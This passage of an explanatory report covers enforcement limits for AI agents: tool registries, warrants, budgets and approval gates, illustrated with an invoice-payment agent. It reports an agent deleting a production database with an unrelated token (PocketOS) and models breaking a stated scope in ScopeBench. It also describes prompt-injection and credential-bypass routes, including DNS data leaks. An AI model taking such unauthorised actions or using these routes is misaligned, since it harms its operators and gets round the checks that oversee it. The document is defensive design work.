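Mitchell and colleagues raise a concern about going too far in that direction. People who rarely intervene lose track of what the system is doing, so they are poorly prepared when an important decision arrives. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important points, screens that help a reviewer catch up, rotation of reviewers, and regular practice at the underlying work. These ideas come mostly from research on older kinds of automation and remain largely untested for agents' approval prompts.

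### Dividing the work

Companies that use auto mode already keep some decisions for people. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses it for all his own code but personally checks an agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health told Vorwerck that he had configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

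For the invoice job, the two payments above 3,000 dollars should go to the finance manager under a fixed rule that no classifier can waive. A classifier could save the manager time by first refusing any that are obviously bad. It could also review the ten smaller payments and send any suspicious ones to the manager. To do this well, it would need the invoice and the supplier's bank details from the company's own records, which a design like Claude Code's would leave out.

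The manager's screen should show the original instruction as well as the payment details. The company could also borrow the tester study's method and occasionally insert a false invoice whose payment can never go through. If the manager approves it, the company learns, without losing money, that its gate isn't working.

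## What these limits assume about enforcement

Warrants, budgets and gates work only where an enforcement point checks the call. A gate on `pay_invoice`, for example, has no effect on a payment made some other way.

The requirements for such a check are older than AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a resource. Programs must be unable to bypass it or tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) included the rule against bypasses in their list of design principles, calling it complete mediation.

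Niyikiza's draft standard for warrants lists five threats it does not address: a malicious or compromised issuer, a compromised enforcement point, a stolen private key, harmful use of permitted calls, and theft of the model or its prompt, which could help an attacker manipulate the agent. Budgets and gates are vulnerable to most of the same threats.

### No other route to the same effect

Suppose the company also lets the invoice agent run shell commands, and a configuration file on the same machine contains a key to the bank's payment service. The agent can read the key and send a payment request straight to the bank. Nothing compares the payee with W1, the payment doesn't count against the budget, and the finance manager receives no request. Only the bank can still stop the payment, for example by refusing payees that the company hasn't registered.

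Something similar happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token for Railway, the company hosting PocketOS's database, and used it to delete the production database. The founder, Jer Crane, said the token was in an unrelated file and that he had created it only to manage web domains, according to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*. Railway confirms the main facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found the token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to the whole account, and that Railway's API ran the deletion immediately.

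The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Railway later recovered the database, as Crane confirmed.

Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and an employee explained in Railway's *Postgress volume lost* that deletions through the API bypassed this safeguard. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. This is a stronger fix than a new rule for one agent, because it applies to every person, script or agent that asks Railway to delete a volume.

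An agent's instructions are the only limit on a route that nobody checks. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models security-testing jobs with the permitted scope stated only in the prompt. The models kept to the scope in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs. These jobs could be completed only by breaking the scope, so violations should be rarer in ordinary work, where an agent can usually finish the job legitimately. The model that kept to the scope most often completed only 12.2% of the jobs even when it had no scope restriction, so its record may partly reflect a lack of skill. Writing the scope as a formal document instead of a casual message made no consistent difference.

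### A network with one way through

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* removes the other routes at the network level. Its agents manage software on Kubernetes, where changes go through a component called the API server, but the agents themselves can't connect to it.

| From | To | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Language model | Allowed |
| Agent | Gateway | Allowed |
| Agent | Kubernetes API server | Blocked |
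| Agent | Other internet addresses | Blocked |
| Gateway | Tool servers | Allowed |
| Tool servers | Kubernetes API server | Allowed, with their own credentials |

The tool servers hold the credentials and never return them to the agent, so the agent has no password to misuse or leak. The equivalent for the invoice job would be to keep the bank key inside the payment service and block the agent's machine from connecting to the bank.

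Data can still leave through some small openings. Whatever the agent reads goes to the model's provider, because the agent can't work without the model. The sample network policy also lets agents look up any domain name, so an attacker who runs a domain's name server could receive small amounts of data hidden in those lookups.

The API server applies its own rules. In the sample policy, agents may not delete running services, reduce one to zero copies, or change the parts of the system that control everything else. These rules still apply if an agent steals an agent's token and bypasses the gateway. But the sample covers only the agents' accounts. The operator has to extend it to the tool servers, as the full design recommends, and even then an administrator's token would still pass. The token used in the PocketOS deletion came from the customer's own account, so a rule covering only agents'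 accounts would not have stopped it.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* works through an attack in which someone plants an instruction in a log to make an agent shut down a checkout service. The gateway blocks the call, and the API server would reject it even if the gateway were misconfigured. The paper includes no measurements, so we can't tell from it how often both checks would fail together.

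Extra checks add much less protection if they fail in the same cases. Two gateways that load the same faulty policy will allow the same bad call, and a second copy of a model is a poor backup for the first. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports results from 6,000 tasks run with two agents that used the same model. One agent failed in 39.4% of tasks and the other in 37.2%. If the failures had been independent, both agents would have failed in about 14.6% of tasks, but both failed in 36.3%. The second agent worked from the first one's output, which may explain part of the overlap. However, failures also overlapped strongly in tests where the agents worked separately.

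### An enforcement point that does its job

A warrant's signatures and constraints protect nothing if the enforcement point skips the checks. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) consider checks inside the agent's own process the weakest kind, because whatever breaks or takes over the agent can do the same to the check, and because one team maintains both under pressure to get the agent working. They accept such checks for an agent that has a short, fixed list of actions and deals with no outside parties. The invoice agent has a short list, but it pays outside suppliers, so this exception doesn't cover it.

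A check can also stop working without anyone noticing. While building their own system, Oswal and Cadeddu found that a component meant to verify audit records had verified nothing for 50 days while reporting that it was ready. Its ready status depended on there being no errors, and a disconnected program doesn't produce any.

An operator can test for this fault by regularly sending calls that the enforcement point should refuse, such as a payment from a test account to an invented supplier. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* also suggests switching off the outer checks in turn, to confirm that each remaining one prevents the harm on its own.

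### Careful issuers and protected keys

PocketOS's token covered the whole account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

A stolen issuing key is worse, because the thief can write a warrant for any call. Niyikiza's draft has no way to detect this. The company has to replace the public key that its enforcement points trust, then reissue every legitimate warrant signed with the old key.

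Agents that pass on authority are issuers too. A manipulated invoice agent can't widen W1, but it could give a sub-agent a warrant for the one payment an attacker wants. That warrant would satisfy all the rules for attenuation. Each delegation adds another agent whose choices the company has to trust, which is one reason Niyikiza requires a maximum depth.

A thief who has W1 and the invoice agent's key can make any call that W1 allows until it expires. Niyikiza recommends separate keys for agents that plan work and agents that call tools, so a thief who takes over the planner doesn't also get the tool-calling agent's key.

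Keys can also be stolen from a specialist provider. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 attack on Railway itself. The attacker decrypted some customers' variables, the settings in which applications often keep passwords and keys. The breach affected at most 1.85% of workspaces, about 100,000. A credential that expires within the hour is much less useful to such an attacker than one that lasts for years.

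Signed warrants also depend on the signature scheme. Niyikiza requires each enforcement point to keep a list of permitted signature algorithms and to refuse any warrant that is unsigned or signed with an algorithm not on the list.

### Tools that do what the warrant describes

A warrant authorises a call, but the tool determines what the call does. Niyikiza's draft makes the tool responsible for finding the right account or file. If `pay_invoice` takes a supplier's bank details from an outdated file, a payment can pass every check and still go to the wrong account. The manager's approval for INV-03 includes the account number to prevent this, but the ten smaller payments have no such protection.

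The same action can also have different consequences through different tools. Before Railway changed its API, a user could undo a volume deletion made in the dashboard but not one made through the API. A rule that classified "delete volume" as restorable would have been wrong for the API, so an operator has to classify the particular tool rather than the action's name.

Tools can change after someone approves them. The gateway in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* stores a hash of each tool's description at approval and blocks the tool's server if the description later changes, since the new text could contain instructions to the agent. The hash would not detect a change to the tool's code if the description stayed the same. The design also fixes the exact software version of servers the company runs, but the company can't do this for tools that someone else hosts.

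Oswal and Cadeddu point out that an agent with a compromised component can prove its identity, request only permitted actions and leave accurate records, so the enforcement point detects nothing wrong. They have built separate software to examine an agent's components, but have not yet connected it to the system that authorises calls.

### Records that enforcement points share

Budgets and duplicate checks need a record that every enforcement point can read and update. If the company runs two gateways and each separately enforces a limit of 12 payments, the agent could make 24. Someone who captured a signed payment request could also use it once at each gateway.

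Niyikiza proposes that each request name its intended gateway, so that the other gateway rejects the captured request. Each gateway then needs to keep a record of only its own requests. The gateways still have to share the payment count or divide it in advance. The draft does not specify how several gateways should keep a common record consistent.

### Cancelling authority early

Suppose the company learns at 09:15 that an attacker has W1 and the invoice agent's key. W1 expires at 10:00, so an enforcement point that verifies it offline will accept it for another 45 minutes. Offline verification lets agents keep working when the authorisation server is down and saves a network request at every call. But the enforcement point receives no notice when the company withdraws a warrant. Niyikiza calls this trade-off inherent in the design and relies on short lifetimes to limit the damage.

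Very short lifetimes make the agent dependent on the server again. If warrants lasted one minute, the attacker could use a stolen one for at most a minute, but the agent would need a new one every minute and would soon stop whenever the server was unavailable.

A list of cancelled warrants is a compromise. If each enforcement point downloads the list every five minutes, a cancellation takes effect within five minutes. Niyikiza leaves the details to a possible later document, in which cancelling a warrant would also cancel everything derived from it. Cancelling W1 would then stop W2 without affecting the agent's unrelated jobs.

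Oswal and Cadeddu's system has a kill switch, a control that stops an agent immediately, and checks it at every authorisation. A stopped agent's next call fails, even if its credential is still valid. Every call has to wait for this check, so the check must be fast.

A kill switch can't recall a payment the bank has already accepted, and it has no effect on a credential the agent uses outside the checked route. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* has operators rehearse a single action that revokes the agent's identity, shuts down its processes, cuts off its network access and ends its sessions at the gateway.

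The invoice company can use different checks for different calls. It could accept an offline check when the agent reads a record and consult the kill switch before each payment.

### Failing closed and failing open

A check that depends on a server needs a rule for when the server doesn't answer. A system that fails closed refuses the call, while one that fails open lets it run. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults favours refusal, because it bases access on permission rather than the absence of a prohibition.

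Oswal and Cadeddu also choose a design that fails closed, because a system that fails open loses its guarantees when something goes wrong. An outage in the control system then stops every agent that depends on it, so the control system has to be as reliable as the most important agent it governs.

For the invoice job, failing closed might mean paying a supplier a few hours late. Failing closed does more harm with an agent that restarts failed servers, because the fault it needs to repair may also have disabled the check. Failing open would still be a poor solution, since it gives an attacker a reason to crash the check. It would be safer to give on-call engineers their own way to restart the servers, with credentials that the agent can't reach.

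### Refusing a call and withholding its result

Some checks run only after the tool has finished. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026), which describes a system for recording and controlling agents' actions across platforms, separates the stage before a tool runs from the stages after it. A check on the result can still keep the contents of a confidential file from reaching the model, but it can't prevent a payment that the agent has already made. Withholding the payment confirmation could make things worse, because the agent might assume the payment had failed and try again.

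An approval can have the same weakness. A record may show that the finance manager approved INV-03 even if the payment would have gone out without the approval. Wang therefore adds one of four enforceability classes to the record of each action.

| Enforceability class | What happened | What it would mean for INV-03 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-execution gate | The governing system, or one attached to it, could pause the call before it took effect | The company's gateway could hold the payment until the manager decided |
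| Delegated runtime control | Another control layer enforced the decision, and the governing system kept the record | The company relies on that layer to have held the payment |
| Runtime controlled | The agent's platform ran the call with no firm stop for review | The payment did not have to wait for the manager |
| Observe only | The evidence arrived afterwards | The company can investigate the payment but could not have stopped it |

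Wang rates a check built into the agent's software as strong because it can act before the tool runs. Oswal and Cadeddu call checks inside the agent's process the weakest kind because they may not survive a fault or an attack on the agent. A limit on payments needs to act before the tool runs and keep working through a fault or an attack.

In a test of 96 cases built from 24 templates, Wang's system chose the intended response every time. Without the enforceability classes, accuracy fell to 91.7%, and the share of actions sent for review rose from 29.2% to 37.5%. Wang designed both the system and the test and has not published the individual cases, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the system would perform elsewhere. Only 51.6% of the expected records from the control stages were present, because the test deliberately included platforms that report an agent's actions only afterwards.

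If the company moved the invoice job to such a platform, it could keep its rule for payments above 3,000 dollars word for word, but the 4,000 dollars for INV-03 would leave the account before the manager received the request.

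## How the limits differ from deny-by-default tool registration

Deny-by-default tool registration uses the same enforcement point as warrants, budgets and gates, but the check is much simpler. The enforcement point only looks up the tool's name on a list, and the invoice agent's list of three tools stays the same from job to job.

### How a registry works

An administrator adds tools to the registry, and the agent has no way to add its own. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments* recommends a security review before a tool joins the list. Reviewers scan the specification of the tool's interface, assess the permissions it needs, trace where its data goes and check how it authenticates callers. They record the result in an entry, which for the invoice agent's payment tool might look like this:

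```
REGISTRY ENTRY
  Tool           pay_invoice, version 2.3
  Permissions    create payments from the company account
  Data           confidential
  Reviewed       1 September 2026
  Expires        1 March 2027
```

The registry entry does not include an invoice, a supplier or an amount. Its version number prevents the agent from using a new release that nobody has reviewed, and its expiry date forces someone to review the tool again. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) would also record the format of the arguments, the kind of side effects and a rate limit. A registry with those fields partly overlaps with budgets and gates, but its rules are still the same for every job.

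Developers often connect tools on their own machines, where calls may bypass a central gateway. For these tools, AWS describes a file of approved tool servers that coding software downloads when it starts and typically again every 24 hours. The software blocks servers missing from the file and shuts down any that the company has removed from it, so a removed server could keep running for up to a day.

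When an agent calls an unlisted tool, the enforcement point refuses the call and should record the attempt. Oswal and Cadeddu use these records to find gaps in the list. An operator who sees that agents keep attempting an undefined action can decide whether to define it. Their system keeps one row for each type of action rather than one per attempt, so that an agent stuck in a loop can't fill the table. It stores argument names but not their values, since nobody has yet decided which values are safe to keep.

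A tool that is often refused may deserve a review, but frequent refusals are a poor reason to approve it. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, Silverlock warns that an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine.

### Strengths, and a gap in what refusal protects

A registry is easy to build and test because whether a call is allowed depends only on the tool's name. Even an attacker with complete control of the model can't use tools outside the list. A short list also helps when there is no attacker. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* notes that an agent with hundreds of tools is more likely to choose the wrong one. Once the tools are registered, the company can run each new invoice job without further setup.

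Oswal and Cadeddu point out that refusing by default protects authorisation but does not limit disclosure, which is how much of a call's content leaves the agent's side for a policy service to evaluate. The service might need only the recipient's address to decide whether an email may go out, but an operator could configure the system to send it the body as well.

If the operator forgets to authorise a useful action, somebody notices because the agent's calls fail, but exposing too many fields to the policy service causes no failures or warnings. The invoice company could be sending its suppliers' prices to an outside policy vendor for months without noticing. It has to review its field settings separately, however strict its list of tools is.

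### Standing authority and authority for one task

The four limits involve different decisions, made at different times:

| | Registration | Warrant | Autonomy budget | Escalation gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which tools an agent may use at all | Which calls one task allows | How much the agent may do in total | Whether a particular call may run |
| When | When a tool joins or leaves the list | When a task starts, or an agent delegates part of it | Before the work starts, with a new count at each call | After the agent makes the call |
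| Who decides | An administrator or security reviewer | The principal, an issuing service or a delegating agent | The principal or operator | A person or another authorised reviewer |
| Records needed | The current list | The issuer's public key, plus a record of use if the warrant works only once | A running total that all enforcement points share | The held call, the facts behind it and whether the approval has been used |
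| Left open | Harmful arguments and repetition | Repetition, and harm within the scope | Any bad call that fits under the cap | Calls the rule doesn't cover, and reviewers' mistakes |

A warrant system denies by default, as a tool registry does. Warrant W1 names three tools, and the enforcement point refuses everything else. But a warrant also limits how long the authority lasts and what it is for. W1's authority covers one job and ends at 10:00, whereas a registry grants standing authority, so the agent can call `pay_invoice` at midnight even when it has no invoices to pay.

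Limits on arguments don't turn a standing rule into a warrant. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a rule that lets a user named John process refunds of 500 dollars or less. It restricts the amount, as a warrant would, but it applies every day until someone changes it, and John can make any number of refunds. (The rule as written permits only amounts below 500, so a refund of exactly 500 dollars would fail.)

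A company can use standing rules as an outer boundary and warrants to narrow them for each job. In Silverlock's design, an administrator approves a template for each type of task. When a job starts, the calls it may make are

task template ∩ principal's authority ∩ agent service's authority,

and the rules of whoever owns the data can reduce this set further. A mistake in the template can't give the agent more than the person who started the job already had. The number of templates depends on how many types of task the company has, so running the same job every night adds no policy work.

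### Five events in the invoice job

Suppose the company has the three registered tools, warrant W1, a budget of 12 payments and $18,400, and a gate on payments above $3,000. In each column below, only that column's limit applies.

| Event | Registration | Warrant W1 | Budget | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent calls `edit_supplier`, an unlisted tool | Stops it | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it |
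| It pays 2,900 dollars to an unknown account | Misses it | Stops it | Bounds it | Misses it |
| It pays INV-07 twice | Misses it | Misses it | Bounds it | Misses it |
| Supplier C's bank details change after the manager approves INV-03 | Misses it | Misses it | Bounds it | Stops it |
| It emails payroll data to an outsider | Misses it | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it |

The budget and the gate don't catch a call to an unlisted tool because both cover only payments. A gate based on Waghmare and Sufi's action classes could hold the call, since their scheme puts every unknown tool in the highest class.

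The registry allows a payment to an unknown account because `pay_invoice` is on the list. W1 blocks it because the payee isn't one of the five suppliers. With only the budget and the gate in place, an attacker who knew the threshold could take the whole 18,400 dollars in six payments of 3,000 and one of 400, and the manager would never receive a request.

W1 allows payments for INV-07 but doesn't count them, so it doesn't stop a duplicate. If the duplicate comes early, the budget allows it and later refuses a legitimate payment, because the 12 invoices and the duplicate total 19,550 dollars, which is over the budget. The refusal alerts the company, but only after the extra 1,150 dollars has been paid. Unless the company keeps a record of paid invoices, this is the only event in the table that still costs it money with all four limits in place.

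The gate stops the payment for INV-03 when the bank details change after approval, because the manager's approval included the old account number. If the details change before the manager looks at the request, the manager has to notice the new number and check it with the supplier. A small payment such as INV-07 would not trigger any of the limits. The company could hold the first payment to any recently changed account, whatever the amount.

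**Payroll data.** W1 stops the agent from leaking the payroll file by letting it read only the 12 invoices and five supplier files, and email only the five suppliers. With registration alone, the agent could open the payroll file with `read_records` and send it to anyone with `send_email`. But under W1, if someone had saved payroll figures in a supplier's file by mistake, the agent could still email them to that supplier, just as it could email a supplier a competitor's prices.

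### The order of checks

In Sharma and Shah's design, the software checks a call's format first, then policy, risk and budget. It then runs the call in a sandbox, checks the output and writes a log entry. The design logs refusals as well as permitted calls, so an enforcement point should log a refused call no matter which check it fails.

If every check only read data, the order would affect speed but not the outcome, because a call has to pass them all. But asking a person uses up attention, and reserving part of a budget leaves less for other calls. A sensible order for the invoice job would be:

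1. Look up the tool's name in the registry.
2. Check the warrant and the arguments.
3. Reserve the amount from the budget.
4. If the gate's rule applies, hold the call for the manager.
5. Check again that the warrant is valid and the facts haven't changed, then run the call.

If the system checks the name first, it never has to send the arguments of an unlisted call to a policy service, which limits disclosure. Checking the warrant before the gate keeps requests that could never run from reaching the manager.

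The enforcement point should reserve the money for a payment before waiting for approval. Suppose the agent has paid the ten smaller invoices, and the two larger ones are waiting for the manager. If the enforcement point has reserved 7,400 dollars for them, nothing is left, and it refuses a second payment of INV-07. If it has reserved nothing, the duplicate goes through and 6,250 dollars remains. That isn't enough for both the 4,000-dollar and the 3,400-dollar invoices, so the manager approves a payment that then fails. The enforcement point should release a reservation if the manager refuses the payment or the approval expires.

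### GitLab's three tool modes

None of the systems that follow provides all four limits ready to use. GitLab, a platform for storing and building software, comes closest to plain registration with a gate added. Its *Agent tool governance* describes three modes for each tool. "Always Allow" runs the tool without asking, "Always Ask" holds each call until the user approves or rejects it, and "Always Deny" hides the tool from the agent.

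By default, GitLab allows tools that only read and asks before running tools that write or delete, so it doesn't deny by default in the sense used here. The documentation contradicts this elsewhere, stating that a tool with no rule at any level defaults to "Always Allow". Administrators would be safer setting each tool's mode themselves. The owner of a group of projects sets the rules for the group, and the people who run a project can make them stricter but not looser. If the rules service keeps failing, the agent receives no tools.

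The approval card shows the tool's name and a description of the action, and the documentation doesn't mention the exact arguments. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers who got only a short description approved the most unsafe requests.

The feature has been in beta since GitLab 19.1. As of July 2026, the rules had no effect on agents in CI/CD runners, the machines that build and test code automatically. According to GitLab's *[FF] `duo_workflow_local_tool_governance`*, a rollout notice current in early December 2026, enforcement in code editors, command-line sessions and local chat was off by default, and GitLab was turning it on one group at a time.

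GitLab's rules depend on the tool and the user's role, so they can't limit an agent to one job. SecurityBrief UK reports that customers can cap monthly agent-related spending, but the cap doesn't limit what the agents do.

### AWS's agent policies

AWS routes agents' calls to tools through a gateway, and any agent that can reach the gateway can use a newly added tool immediately unless the customer has added a policy engine. Adding the engine makes the gateway deny-by-default, so any call that no policy permits is refused. A single policy forbidding a call overrides every policy that allows it. Policies can depend on the user, the call's arguments and the time of day.

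AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that new policies and engines attached to a gateway are enforced by default. Customers can switch either to a log-only mode, which records what the policy would have done. This helps them find out how much legitimate work a new rule would block, but an engine left in log-only mode blocks nothing, even if every policy in it is marked active. Regularly making a test call that should be blocked would reveal this.

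Customers have to build their own escalation gates and limits on the number of calls. For the gates, AWS recommends a workflow that pauses the agent, asks for approval, and follows up if nobody answers. For the limits, it recommends separate services that restrict how often an agent can call a tool. AWS also describes temporary credentials that narrow an agent's usual permissions, which is closer to a warrant. The agent's software requests these credentials itself, and the usual permissions still exist, so the narrowing seems to depend on the software using the right credentials.

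AWS announced more controls in December 2026. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports on a service that gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity, which would make it easier to tie permissions to one agent. Another service, Greenlight, combines policies with automated reasoning, a mathematical method of checking what a system can do. It is in public preview, according to TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* (2026). Administrators can also set dollar limits for users and groups, but according to ITPro's *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (2026), these limits cap spending on models, not what an agent pays out.

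AWS rates the risk of having no tool registry as medium and the risk of having no authorisation for tool calls as high. This fits the invoice job, where the registry stops only one of the five events.

### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

The Agent Access Model is a reference architecture, a plan that others can build from rather than a configurable product. It relies mainly on warrants. Each job receives a credential that expires when the job ends, and both the harness and the network block anything the job's policy doesn't name. People approve templates and a few high-risk actions that those templates already allow. They can't expand a running job's authority, so an agent that needs more has to start a new job. The model's five principles don't include a cap on total calls or spending.

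Silverlock adds the Trust Ratchet to an ordinary warrant. This rule removes permissions when a job touches protected data and never restores them. Silverlock's example is a nightly finance job that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers and posts a summary to a chat channel. At first, the agent is also allowed to open a support case with the processor. When the report arrives, the harness withholds it from the model until every enforcement point has confirmed that the routes to the processor and its support desk are closed. One ledger contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent attempts this, but the harness blocks it, even though the original grant allowed support cases.

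This would help with the payroll email, because an agent that had read confidential data could be blocked from emailing outside addresses. But the invoice agent has to email suppliers after it reads their files, so a simple version of the rule would block legitimate notices. In Silverlock's example, the agent can still post its summary through a tool that accepts only a reference to a stored result, with fixed fields and no free text. The invoice company could build a similar tool that sends a standard payment notice.

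The finance job is an illustration and isn't based on measurements. Silverlock also describes serving several people with different permissions as an unsolved problem for agents. If an agent reads revenue figures for Alice and then answers a question from Bob, who isn't allowed to see them, it isn't clear how to keep the figures out of the answer.

### Signed mandates in agent payments

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed mandates instead of a list of tools. Merchants and payment companies check the mandates with ordinary code, so enforcement doesn't depend only on the agent's operator. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two modes. When the user is present, they approve the exact purchase, which amounts to a gate on every payment. When the user is absent, the agent works under an open mandate.

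AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the constraints an open mandate can contain, including permitted payees, a range for each amount, and limits on total spending and the number of payments. An open mandate can therefore act as both a warrant and a budget. In AP2's *Flow Examples*, a merchant or payment provider that can't tell whether a constraint is met can escalate by returning an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase.

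The protection depends on which constraints the mandate contains. The example in the documentation has one permitted payee, a maximum of 200 dollars and a lifetime of one hour, but no total budget. AP2 recommends the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish, but doesn't require an expiry time. The example gives its 200-dollar maximum in cents, as 20,000, while a separate sample budget of 1000.00 appears to be in dollars. Software that treated the 20,000 as dollars would allow a hundred times what the user intended.

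To prevent duplicate purchases, AP2 forbids a shopping agent from presenting an open mandate again until it receives a rejection for the previous attempt. But AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so a payment provider would be unwise to rely on the agent's software to follow this rule. AP2 also might not catch Supplier C's changed bank details, because its examples identify a payee by ID, name and website.

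These details may change. Google created AP2 and announced in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was handing the protocol to that industry association. The alliance is now developing its own specifications from contributions by Google and Mastercard.

### When registration alone is enough

Registration is enough when the company could tolerate the worst call each listed tool allows, repeated as often as the agent can make it. An agent that answers staff questions from published manuals might pass this test with a single search tool. Adding a tool that opens any web address could make the agent fail if it also reads private files, because it could send their contents out in the address. The invoice agent fails because it could use `pay_invoice` to pay the wrong payee.

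Oswal and Cadeddu make an exception for agents that need only simple checks, and a registry of a few harmless tools is about as simple as a check can be. The exception also requires that nobody outside the company will ever need proof of what the agent did.

A company can also enforce tighter limits through registration by building narrower tools. Suppose it replaces `pay_invoice` with `pay_approved_invoice`, which accepts only an invoice number. The tool looks up the supplier and the amount in the company's records, and it refuses an invoice that is unapproved or already paid. Registration would then be enough to prevent duplicate payments, payments to unknown suppliers and payments of the wrong amount, and the company would not need to issue a warrant for each job.

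This puts the limits in the tool's code, which somebody has to write and test, and the company needs a separate tool for each narrow purpose. The agent would also still be authorized to pay any approved invoice at any time, including ones the company meant to delay. And if a fraudster changes Supplier C's bank details in the company's records, the narrower tool will pay the new account just as `pay_invoice` would.
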